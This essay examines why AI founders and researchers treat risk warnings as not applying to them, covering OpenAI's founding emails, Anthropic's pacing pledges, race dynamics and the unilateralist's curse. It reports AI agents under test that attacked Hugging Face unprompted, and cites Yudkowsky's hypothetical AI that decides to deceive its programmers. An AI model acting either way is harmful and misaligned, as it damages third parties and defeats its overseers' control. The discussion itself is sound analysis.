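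Developers faced other obstacles besides unclear responsibility. Nine said they had little guidance about the risks of such new products, and 22 said safeguards would add to their engineering work. A developer who says a risk belongs to another team may believe it, or may be short of time and glad of a reason not to deal with it. We can't tell which from the interviews, for the same reason that researchers struggle to separate causes from excuses in surveys of smokers.

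### When the work really is safe

In 2020 NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tried to make every author consider the question by requiring papers to include a statement about their broader impact, including possible harms to society. Authors could no longer say that nobody had asked them or that it was someone else's job, but they could write that the requirement didn't apply to their paper. For abstract mathematics this might well be true. Readers couldn't tell from such a statement whether its author had thought carefully and was right or just wanted to finish the paper. The conference replaced the statements with a checklist the following year.

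The studies of biologists have the same weakness. Most of the researchers in Greene and colleagues' survey worked with relatively low-risk organisms. When asked how much harm each risk could do if their laboratory weren't careful, 71 of 91 answered "none" or "a small amount", and many of them were probably right. They still fell short of the standard they had set for a typical scientist in their field, but that isn't a contradiction if they were picturing someone who works with more dangerous organisms.

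The Swiss interviewees also had reasonable grounds for feeling safe. They said their pathogens weren't very harmful or didn't infect humans, or that they were studying how a pathogen behaves, not engineering a new one. Engel-Glatter and Ienca confirm that none of the interviewees' projects met the American advisory board's definition of dual-use research of concern. By that definition, 19 interviewees were right to think that the general warning they had heard didn't apply to them.

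AI developers can be right about their own product and still overlook a danger. Suppose 1,000 companies each sell a product that eliminates 50 jobs. Each developer can correctly say that her product barely affects employment in a country of millions of workers, but together the products eliminate 50,000 jobs. Asking her to examine her product more carefully wouldn't help, because she isn't wrong about it.

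To find out how many scientists are wrong about their own work, researchers would need an independent judgement of each project. For example, experts could rate the projects without knowing what the scientists had said about them, and researchers could compare the answers. Neither American survey did this, and the IBM study relied on developers' reports on their own products.

The Swiss study came closest, and one of its interviews shows why even an official definition may not settle whether research could be misused. A scientist had found that some strains of a pathogen on the American select agent list lacked the markers that one detection method relies on. The project was meant to show the method's limits and didn't count as dual-use research of concern. But during the interview, the scientist realised that somebody could misuse the result.

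## AI founders who took the warning as a reason to build

Several founders of AI companies heard that AI might be catastrophic, believed it, and concluded that they ought to build it. Their argument runs roughly like this:

- The technology is dangerous.
- Somebody will build it whatever we do.
- We are more careful than they are.
- So we should build it first.

The argument assumes that one's own project is safer than other people's and that not building would change nothing. A more frightening warning gives someone who believes both a stronger reason to hurry, because it makes a careless rival's success look worse.

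### How three companies began

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from court records. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If someone was going to develop it anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation", and they launched OpenAI that December.

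Altman didn't explain in the email why someone other than Google would be safer. Later messages in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contain a partial explanation. He suggested that a foundation own the technology and that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, decide how to use it for the good of the world. He also planned to require the board's consent before OpenAI released anything that might endanger humanity. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won.

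Private emails are better evidence than speeches of what founders believed. But Altman was seeking support from a man who had publicly warned about AI, so he had reason to present the company as a response to the danger.

Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and started xAI in 2023. *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023) reports that he said artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-like abilities, seemed certain to arrive, and that he could be either "a spectator or a participant". He thought spectators could do little to influence the outcome, and he didn't want one company to dominate. He also thought the safest AI would be as curious and truth-seeking as possible.

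By June 2025 his reasons had changed. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him saying that AI would probably be good for humanity, but that even if it weren't, he would like to be alive to see it happen. This reason for building AI doesn't require him to believe that he is more careful than his rivals.

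Dario Amodei left OpenAI with six colleagues and started Anthropic in 2021. In a 2025 CBS News interview, *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning*, he agreed that AI was an experiment and said Anthropic was trying to put "bumpers or guardrails" on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless.

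OpenAI began as an alternative to Google. People who left OpenAI later started Anthropic and xAI, and each new company gave the next founder another rival to worry about.

### Whether somebody else would have built it anyway

Google was already working on AI in 2015, so Altman was probably right that he couldn't prevent its development by staying out. But a company that tries to lead the field speeds up that development. In July 2017, Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, wrote that the company needed the best AI results every year and should expand from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought that with enough money it could set "the initial conditions under which AGI is born". OpenAI (2024) published the email during its legal dispute with Musk.

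Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years of safety research before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. It seems to follow that a company does serious harm if it makes AI arrive a year or two sooner. He answers that extra time was less useful when AI was primitive. He says the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because studying the dangers of that year's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

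This reply is reasonable but incomplete. With extra years, researchers could have trained more people and governments could have written laws. Today's models may be much better to study, but if earlier competition made them arrive sooner, it also left less time to prepare for them.

Founders who say that others will build AI anyway are often referring to one another. If three companies each continue because the other two would, each is right about its rivals, but all three could stop if they were able to agree on it. China makes this harder, since an agreement among American companies wouldn't bind Chinese ones. *Making Sense of the Death Race* objects that AI researchers now cite China as their reason but didn't when OpenAI began.

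In July 2017, Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans and warned, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." If he was right, building AI first might not keep it from China, because a company that couldn't protect its models would be doing the research for both countries.

### Whether the founders are more careful

Nearly everyone overrates their own moral qualities, and in the survey of new business owners described earlier, the poorly prepared were about as confident as the well prepared. A founder's belief that she is the careful one is therefore weak evidence that she is. The founders' colleagues were in a better position to judge, and some had doubts.

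In September 2017, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, told Musk that the structure he wanted could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They pointed out that he feared DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create a dictatorship, and said it would be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator. In the same email, they told Altman they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement because they didn't understand what he wanted. Sutskever, Brockman, Musk and Altman were all worried about AI and had worked together for almost two years. But they were negotiating over who would control the company, which may have made them more suspicious of each other.

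Anthropic can point to some sacrifices. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes Amodei saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. Such a delay is better evidence of care than a statement of good intentions, although only the company knows how much it lost.

Some evidence points the other way. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Amodei admits that Anthropic has had similar but less severe incidents. He argues that every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. This is an unusually direct attempt to stop AI builders from dismissing a rival's accident as someone else's problem.

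A company can also be more careful than its rivals and still not be careful enough. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. *Making Sense of the Death Race* compares this with the risk bridge engineers generally aim for, which is less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years. If a careless company carried a 20 percent risk and Anthropic were ten times as careful, Anthropic's 2 percent risk would still be 2,000 times what those engineers accept.

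A founder could reply that an engineer can choose not to build the bridge, whereas someone else will build AI if the founder doesn't. The reply is sound if her taking part would reduce the risk. But it relies heavily on the claim that nobody can stop the others.

### The best case for joining

The strongest defence of Anthropic is that it can make AI less risky even if another company builds the most powerful systems first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on how companies train, test and restrain their models, and that one company can change how the others do this. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

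Anthropic publishes safety methods that rivals can adopt. It also asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in the practices. He calls this approach a "Race to the Top" and distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He claims the whole industry can be safer than it would have been without Anthropic.

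A made-up example shows what this could achieve. Imagine four companies that are equally likely to finish first, each with a 3 percent chance of causing a disaster if it does. A fifth, more careful company joins, with a 1 percent chance. If it changes nothing else, the overall risk falls from 3 percent to

(4 × 3% + 1%) / 5 = 2.6%

If the others copy its methods and cut their own risks to 2 percent, the overall risk falls to 1.8 percent, so the newcomer does more good through its influence than through its own care. But if the extra competition makes the others hurry, and their risks rise to 3.5 percent, the overall risk is

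(4 × 3.5% + 1%) / 5 = 3%

and the newcomer has achieved nothing.

Amodei acknowledges that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over other companies but also speeds the field up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can set an example from second place. If most of the benefit doesn't depend on being ahead, Anthropic needs another reason to stay ahead.

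At least one rival has clearly followed Anthropic's lead. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman soon said OpenAI would do the same. It is harder to see how much faster OpenAI and Google have moved because Anthropic exists, so nobody can say with confidence which effect is larger.

### When a warning removes the careful builders

Founders can also defend staying by arguing that less careful people would remain if they left. Careful people are presumably more likely to heed a warning, so a warning may leave a field to the careless. This is a form of what economists call adverse selection, as when high insurance prices drive away healthy customers and leave the sick ones.

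In an invented field of 100 builders, 50 are cautious and each has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident. The other 50 are incautious and each has a 3 percent chance. A warning persuades 60 percent of the cautious builders to leave but only 10 percent of the incautious ones.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious builders | 50 | 20 |
| Incautious builders | 50 | 45 |
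| Expected accidents if everyone finishes | 2.0 | 1.55 |
| Risk if one randomly drawn builder finishes first and the rest stop | 2.0% | about 2.4% |

If every builder can cause a separate accident, the warning helps, because

20 × 1% + 45 × 3% = 1.55 expected accidents

If only the first builder to finish matters, the warning does harm. The average risk among the 65 remaining builders is 1.55 / 65, or about 2.4 percent.

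Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses fit the first case, since each can have its own leak. AI could fit either case. Any company's agents can attack another company's computers, so a warning that halved the number of companies would probably prevent some attacks. But if the first company to build a superintelligence determines what happens to everyone else, which company that is matters more than how many companies there are.

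The example leaves out two ways the warning could reduce risk. A field with fewer builders may move more slowly, which would give researchers more time to make the technology safe. The builders who stay may also become more careful. If the 45 incautious builders cut their risk from 3 percent to about 2.4 percent, the risk from a randomly drawn winner would fall back to 2 percent. Critics could therefore avoid much of the problem by also asking those who build anyway to work more carefully.

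Adverse selection also gives outsiders less reason to trust the builders who remain. Half of the builders were cautious before the warning, but only 20 of the 65 who remain are, or about 31 percent. All 65 may still say they stayed because careful people shouldn't abandon the field. The related unilateralist's curse is another reason for doubt, because when anyone can act alone, the most mistaken optimist goes ahead.

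It is unclear how often careful people leave a field in practice because of its dangers. Some life scientists surveyed in 2007 had left an area of research because of security worries, but the survey didn't measure whether they were more careful than the people who stayed. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the industry was gambling with people's lives. One resignation isn't enough to show that the careful employees are leaving.

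### Warnings that attract builders

A warning can also bring new people into a field. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "attention hazard" for the risk created by drawing attention to a powerful idea, even one that is already known. Someone who wants to cause harm has many facts to search through, and can learn from a public warning which ones are worth pursuing.

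In 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's leader, wrote to a colleague that they had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only when their enemies repeatedly expressed concern about how easy the weapons were to make. The journalist Alan Cullison found the message on a computer he obtained in Kabul and described it in *Inside Al-Qaeda's Hard Drive* (2004).

Warnings about AI may have attracted money to AI founders. *Making Sense of the Death Race* suggests that in 2015 executives could raise tens of millions of dollars by telling worried funders that AI might end the world. This is a suspicion about motives from opponents of the companies, but emails do show that a worried funder backed a new AI company. In November 2015, Musk told Brockman that OpenAI should announce a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't provide.

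Governments can also take a warning about AI's power as a reason to want it. After Amodei called for a slowdown, Donald Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei hadn't told him anything new about AI's importance, so this isn't clear evidence that the warning made him more eager to race. But someone who already wants to win has little reason to slow down on hearing that AI could soon be powerful enough to take over the internet.

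### From a pledge to pause to a call for pacing

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it must take as its models become more capable. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

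In June, Anthropic made another conditional promise in *When AI builds itself*, an essay about AI systems that help to develop their successors. The company expected to slow or pause its work if the other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Lawfare). TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* summarises the reasoning that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead. Fortune (2026) thought it unlikely that the others would agree, since three of the main laboratories were preparing to go public. Anthropic had filed its own paperwork the week before.

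In July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). Inc. Russia reported that the letter had 1,178 signatures and the support of OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories were asking for a way to slow down later, so they could sign without promising to slow their own work.

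Amodei went further in September and wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

The evaluators were the only part of the plan that Anthropic committed to without waiting for others. Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Altman wrote that companies didn't need a law or an exemption from competition rules to act, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically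 On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month.

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced more steps that didn't depend on other companies. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. Amodei wanted the industry to wait 60 to 90 days.

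Anthropic continued smaller research projects during the delay, which would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and related work. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original schedule, so they can't check whether anything was delayed. The author still believes there was a delay because Anthropic had mentioned one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

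OpenAI published its own essay the same day, saying it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that the next day, Altman told an audience in Las Vegas he expected progress to accelerate again in 2027. These positions are compatible, since he had said that pacing didn't mean stopping. But his forecast suggests that he didn't yet expect pacing to make the industry slower than it had been in 2026.

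### Whether "we will if they will" is an exemption

A company that promises to slow down if others do may accept that the warning applies to everyone, including itself, but think that stopping alone would only hand the lead to somebody worse.

This can be a reasonable position. Consider a builder with one rival, who values the four possible outcomes like this:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
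| She pauses | 10 | 1 |
| She races | 8 | 4 |

She would most like both of them to pause, but she will race unless she thinks the chance that her rival will pause is above 60 percent. At 50 percent, pausing is worth 5.5 to her on average and racing is worth 6. If inspections convinced her that the chance was 80 percent, she would pause, because pausing would be worth 8.2 and racing 7.2.

Other builders could make the same promise without meaning it. One who valued racing alone at 12 would race even if she were certain her rival would pause, though she would still accept a pause enforced on both of them. Another might value a joint pause at only 3 because she thinks the world needs the technology soon. She would oppose even an enforced pause, but could safely promise to join one she never expected to happen. Tech Trenches makes this complaint about Anthropic's June pledge, calling it "a pledge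 that never has to be kept".

To tell these builders apart, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who mattered. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great, and he thinks companies can build it safely. A pause that included everyone would remove only the first of these reasons. Amodei may therefore want to slow the race but not stop it, in which case he isn't just waiting for his rivals to agree to stop.

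A builder who sincerely wants a joint slowdown should also help make one possible. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* explains that this is difficult because a slowdown is hard to verify. Satellites could count the missiles that the Cold War SALT treaties limited, but a data centre training a new AI looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions, so companies would have to let inspectors in. Infobae is right that admitting evaluators doesn't slow Anthropic down, but it does make it easier for rivals to check a later promise to slow down. This is the best evidence that Anthropic's conditional promises are more than an excuse.

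The same article describes a mathematical model of a race between a leader and a laggard. In one situation, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not if it loses access to computer chips. If that is right, warnings could still help bring about a joint slowdown by convincing the rivals a cautious builder fears.

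The claim that stopping alone would achieve nothing is also less convincing from a leading company than from a small one. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter article about the September essay, describes two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, as dominating the frontier. If either stopped, the other would lose its closest competitor and might feel less pressure to hurry. Or it might take the customers of the company that stopped and carry on at the same speed.

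A company can take a partial step on its own without waiting for everyone to agree. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a compromise of this kind, since Amodei recommends at least 60 days for everyone. He says Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time. If rivals adopted similar waits and Anthropic then extended its own to 60 days, that would be good evidence that its rivals had been the obstacle. If it stayed at 14 days, the more likely explanation would be that Anthropic didn't want to accept the drawbacks of a longer wait.

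## When a builder is justified in thinking itself an exception

Some builders are safer than others, and if a warning made all of them stop, the world would lose what the safe ones could have achieved. Whether a builder should think she is safe depends on how common safe builders are and whether she knows anything about her project that an unsafe builder couldn't also say about his.

If only two of 20 builders are safe but all 20 say they are, an outsider learns nothing from hearing one of them say so, because an unsafe builder would say the same thing. The chance that this builder is safe is still 2 in 20, or 10 percent. The same is true for the builder herself if she has only her confidence to go on, since the other 19 are confident too.

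Now suppose there is a test that safe builders pass 90 percent of the time and unsafe builders pass 30 percent of the time. If she passes, the chance that she is safe rises to

(2 × 0.9) / (2 × 0.9 + 18 × 0.3) = 1.8 / 7.2 = 25%

This is an improvement, but three out of four builders who pass are still unsafe. The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more often safe builders have it than unsafe ones. The table shows the same calculation for other evidence a builder might cite, using invented figures.

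| What the builder can point to | Safe builders who have it | Unsafe builders who have it | Chance that she is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sincere belief that her project is safe | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Five years without a catastrophe | 99.5% | 90.4% | 11% |
| A safety team | 100% | 80% | 12% |
| A pass in one of two attempts at the test | 99% | 51% | 18% |
| A pass at the first attempt | 90% | 30% | 25% |
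| Passes in two independent tests | 81% | 9% | 50% |
| Passes in four independent tests | 66% | 0.8% | 90% |

A clean record is weak evidence of safety when catastrophes are rare. The table assumes that a safe builder has a 0.1 percent chance of causing one each year and an unsafe builder 2 percent. At those rates, most unsafe builders also get through five years without a catastrophe. A pass is less informative if builders can retake the test and report only the better result. Four passes are evidence this strong only if the tests are independent. If all the inspectors use the same checklist, a builder who has fooled one will probably fool the rest.

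A builder should become more confident only on evidence that unsafe builders would tend to lack. She also needs some idea of what share of builders are safe, which nobody can observe for a technology that hasn't yet caused a catastrophe. If half were safe, passing a test once would raise her chance of being safe to 75 percent, but a different starting share would give a different result. Two people who agree about her test result could therefore still disagree about whether she should go ahead.

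### Correcting for a bias that most people share

The philosopher Adam Elga's *On overrating oneself... and knowing it* (2003, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2005) considers what someone should do on learning that people usually overrate themselves. Elga believed the psychological research and had no reason to think he was an exception, so he concluded that he ought to lower his opinion of himself. But he couldn't keep it lowered once he left his desk. He says he would easily have reduced his estimate of how long he spends in lifts if he had learned that people overestimate it.

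Elga's principle is that nobody should hold a belief that goes against what they reasonably think their evidence supports. His friend Daria broke it openly. She agreed that studies counted strongly against astrology and that she had no comparable evidence for it, but she kept believing in it because it made her happy.

Elga considers three excuses for not correcting one's opinion of oneself, and a builder could use any of them. She might say, for example, that the research is only statistical and shows nothing about her in particular. He replies with the case of a pilot who learns mid-flight that altimeters tend to read too high. The pilot should assume that he is lower than his altimeter indicates, even though nobody has tested the one in his plane.

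Or she might say that people rate themselves highly because they choose standards that suit them, as when cautious drivers value caution and fast drivers value decisiveness. Elga accepts that this happens but points out that people also overrate themselves when the standard is fixed, such as when predicting how quickly they will recover from an illness.

Finally, she might say that she is exempt from the findings because the researchers didn't study her group. Elga answers that researchers have found the bias in managers and professors as well as students. He knew of no study of philosophers, but saw every reason to expect the same bias in them.

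These replies are convincing about the direction of the correction, but not about how large it should be. If altimeters read 300 feet too high on average, a pilot whose altimeter shows 2,000 feet should assume he is at about 1,700, but a builder has no such figure to correct by. Elga also relied on research from the 1980s and 1990s, before Harris and Hahn showed that unbiased people can look optimistic, so the right correction may be smaller than he thought.

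Brian (2004), in *Self-Evaluation*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, objects that two rivals can each rationally think they are better than the other. His example is two American football teams that each expect, before the season starts, to finish above the other. Both should be glad to swap their picks in the next draft of new players, since weaker teams choose earlier. Each of two laboratories could likewise have good grounds for thinking it is the safer one, because it knows things about itself that the other doesn't. But at most one of them is right, and a laboratory that knows its rival is just as confident, on similar grounds, has little reason to rely on its own confidence.

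Elga's modest solution to his own problem is to alternate between a reflective state, in which he allows for the bias, and an everyday state, in which he forgets about it. He thinks this is less unreasonable than what Daria does, because he corrects himself whenever someone reminds him. For a builder, the state that matters is the one she is in when she makes a decision. She may doubt herself sincerely at a conference on risk and feel sure again on the morning of a dangerous experiment. She could guard against this by writing down, while she is still in doubt, what would make her call the experiment off.

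### The case against deferring to the average

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people shouldn't assume by default that their judgement is no better than average. He calls the opposing view modest epistemology. As he describes it, someone who thinks she reasons unusually well should consider only how reliable people who think that about themselves tend to be. She should ignore her particular reasons, because cranks also have reasons for thinking they reason well.

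Yudkowsky says that this rule leads to absurd conclusions. Dreamers usually think they are awake. If about a third of the times when people think they are awake occur in dreams, anyone following the rule should conclude that there is about a one in three chance she is asleep now. But someone who is awake has plenty of evidence of it, and she may use that evidence even though a dreamer would misjudge his own. He adds that probability theory requires people to use everything they know. A person who has studied common errors of reasoning and practised avoiding them should expect to do somewhat better than people who haven't.

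He is right that a builder shouldn't throw away evidence about her own project, and the calculation with the 20 builders includes that evidence by starting from the average and then adjusting for the test. But the dream example helps her less than it seems to, because being awake is very different from dreaming, whereas a safe project and an unsafe one can look exactly alike to the people running them until something goes wrong.

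Yudkowsky also describes a time when he trusted himself and was wrong. He spent about two months writing a script for lessons on how to ignore sunk costs (money or effort one can't get back). His colleague Anna Salamon had wanted to improvise a lesson with volunteers and see what happened. The script failed. An outsider comparing their records at the time would have backed Yudkowsky, so deferring to the person with the better reputation wouldn't have helped. Afterward, he was more hesitant to disagree with Salamon when she had already heard his reasons.

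A builder could test her own judgement by writing down how often she expects equipment to fail or staff to break safety rules, asking a sceptical colleague to do the same, and seeing who was closer. If the colleague is usually closer, she should give his doubts about the whole project more weight. Being good at predicting small failures doesn't guarantee that anyone can predict a catastrophe, but it is better evidence of good judgement than confidence is. She can also defer to someone other than the average builder, such as an outside expert with nothing to gain from the project.

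### When anyone can act alone

Even a builder with no bias has reason to doubt herself if other people could have taken the same step and chose not to. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin released some, thinking a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

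Suppose that a step is in fact dangerous, and that each of 20 actors has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them takes it is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

With five actors the chance would be about 23 percent, and with 100 it would be more than 99 percent.

In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each actor's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error, and any actor whose estimate is above zero goes ahead. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each actor has about a 16 percent chance of going ahead by mistake. With four actors, the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent. This happens even though every actor wants what is best for everybody and the errors are as likely to be too low as too high, because the actor with the highest estimate decides whether the project goes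 ahead. As a group grows, its highest estimate tends to get further above the true value, even though its average estimate tends to get closer to it.

A builder can apply this to her own case. Suppose half of all such steps are safe, and she judges a step correctly 95 percent of the time. When she judges a step safe, she should be 95 percent confident that it is. If she learns that an equally reliable rival independently judged the same step dangerous, her confidence should fall to 50 percent. If a second such rival independently judged it dangerous too, her confidence should fall to 5 percent. But if her rivals held back only because they lacked the money, she has no reason to change her mind.

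The 64 percent figure also assumes that the actors make mistakes independently. If all 20 relied on the same study, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance that anyone took the dangerous step would be only 5 percent. AI companies read much of the same research and hire one another's staff, so their mistakes probably overlap. This weakens the curse, but it also means that a builder shouldn't be very reassured when her rivals agree with her.

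### How to lift the curse, and whether to

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel out the effect. They could first share their evidence and reasoning. This may be impossible if they don't know who the others are, or dangerous if the information is itself the hazard. Even people who have shared everything may still disagree.

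Actors who can't communicate could require a higher estimate of a project's value before going ahead. Sensible bidders at an auction similarly offer less than they think an item is worth, because the winner is usually whoever overestimated it most. In one version of the model, the projects' values and the errors in estimating them both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor should then go ahead only if its own estimate is above 0.54 when there are two actors, or above 1 when there are four. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could do such calculations for real decisions.

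They also suggest leaving the decision to the group, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". A builder who did this could still believe her project was safe, but wouldn't act on that belief unless the group allowed it. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action, but everyone would then depend on one person's judgement. More realistically, people could follow existing laws, hold a majority vote or imagine how one would turn out. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the research.

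A full vote may not be necessary. In the example with 20 actors, requiring one other actor to agree would cut the chance of the dangerous step from 64 percent to about 26 percent, and requiring two others would cut it to about 8 percent. The same requirement would also block good ideas. Suppose a step is beneficial but so unconventional that each actor has only a 10 percent chance of seeing its value. Someone will take it 88 percent of the time if anyone can act alone, but only about 32 percent if two others must agree.

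Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their principle, since many advances came from people who defied the opinion of their time. But people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. The paper discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them, but Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote might have favoured him if it had included people outside the government.

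An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, presses the objection further. Its other examples of beneficial unilateralists include Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Stanislav Petrov. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, so someone who wants to stop a project should point to specific harms, not to a general rule of deference. This is good advice, but the examples aren't very close to a builder's situation. The model assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good, and the people Tubman and Schindler defied were not. Petrov, a Soviet officer who treated a missile alert as a false alarm in 1983, declined to take a dangerous step, whereas a builder is deciding whether to take one.

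The curse also matters less when later checks can stop a harmful step. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. She should pass it on, because later stages of testing are meant to catch such problems. If later checks stopped 95 percent of dangerous steps, the 64 percent chance in the earlier example would fall to about 3 percent. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI involves all three.

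Voting has a weakness that matters particularly for dangerous technology. A vote among people able to carry out a project may exclude those who decided long ago that it was a bad idea and so never acquired the means. In the invented field of 100 builders described earlier, 20 cautious builders and 45 incautious ones remained after a warning. A vote among those 65 would reflect the views of the people the warning had failed to persuade.

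### Rules that hold even against a good argument

A builder who can't consult anyone can still hold herself to a rule. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests that people evolved a tendency to seize power while sincerely believing that they are doing it for everyone's benefit. He compares this to running on "corrupted hardware". If he is right, a builder's feeling that the world would benefit from her taking control is poor evidence that it would.

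His solution is a rule against cheating to seize power even when doing so would benefit the group. He avoids saying "even when it seems" to benefit the group, because people would answer that in their case it really would. A warning to builders could likewise say "Don't build this even if your project is safe", because "even if you think your project is safe" invites the reply "I don't just think so".

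In *Ethical Injunctions*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky compares such exceptions to winning lottery tickets. Some ticket will win, but nobody can know which one in time to buy it. He adds that some kinds of action occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person never considered, so the person's calculation makes the action look better than it is.

Yudkowsky argues that if a builder who knows all this tries to allow for it and calculates again, the second calculation may be as corrupt as the first. He imagines an unfinished AI that concludes it should deceive its programmers. He would want it to shut down automatically, without first checking whether deception was justified, because whatever fault led to the conclusion would probably affect the check too.

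When a builder really is an exception, such rules deprive the people its project would have helped, such as patients waiting for a cure. Suppose each of the two safe builders would produce 10 units of benefit and each of the 18 unsafe ones would do 100 units of harm. A rule that stops all 20 gives up 20 units of benefit to prevent 1,800 units of harm. Exempting builders who pass the test would recover 18 units of benefit on average but allow 540 units of harm. The exemption would be worth making only if fewer than 1 percent of unsafe builders could pass. But if 19 of the 20 builders were safe, stopping them all would give up 190 units of benefit to prevent 100 units of harm.

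Yudkowsky accepts that a cautious person will sometimes refuse to steal a loaf of bread that would have helped her more than its loss hurt the baker. He also isn't sure that any rule should be absolute, and gives a hard case from the Second World War. Norwegian saboteurs boarded a ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. A watchman discovered them and agreed to keep quiet, believing they were fleeing the Gestapo. The saboteurs didn't warn him, and 18 people died when the ferry sank. Yudkowsky can't bring himself to condemn them, though he notes that Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway.

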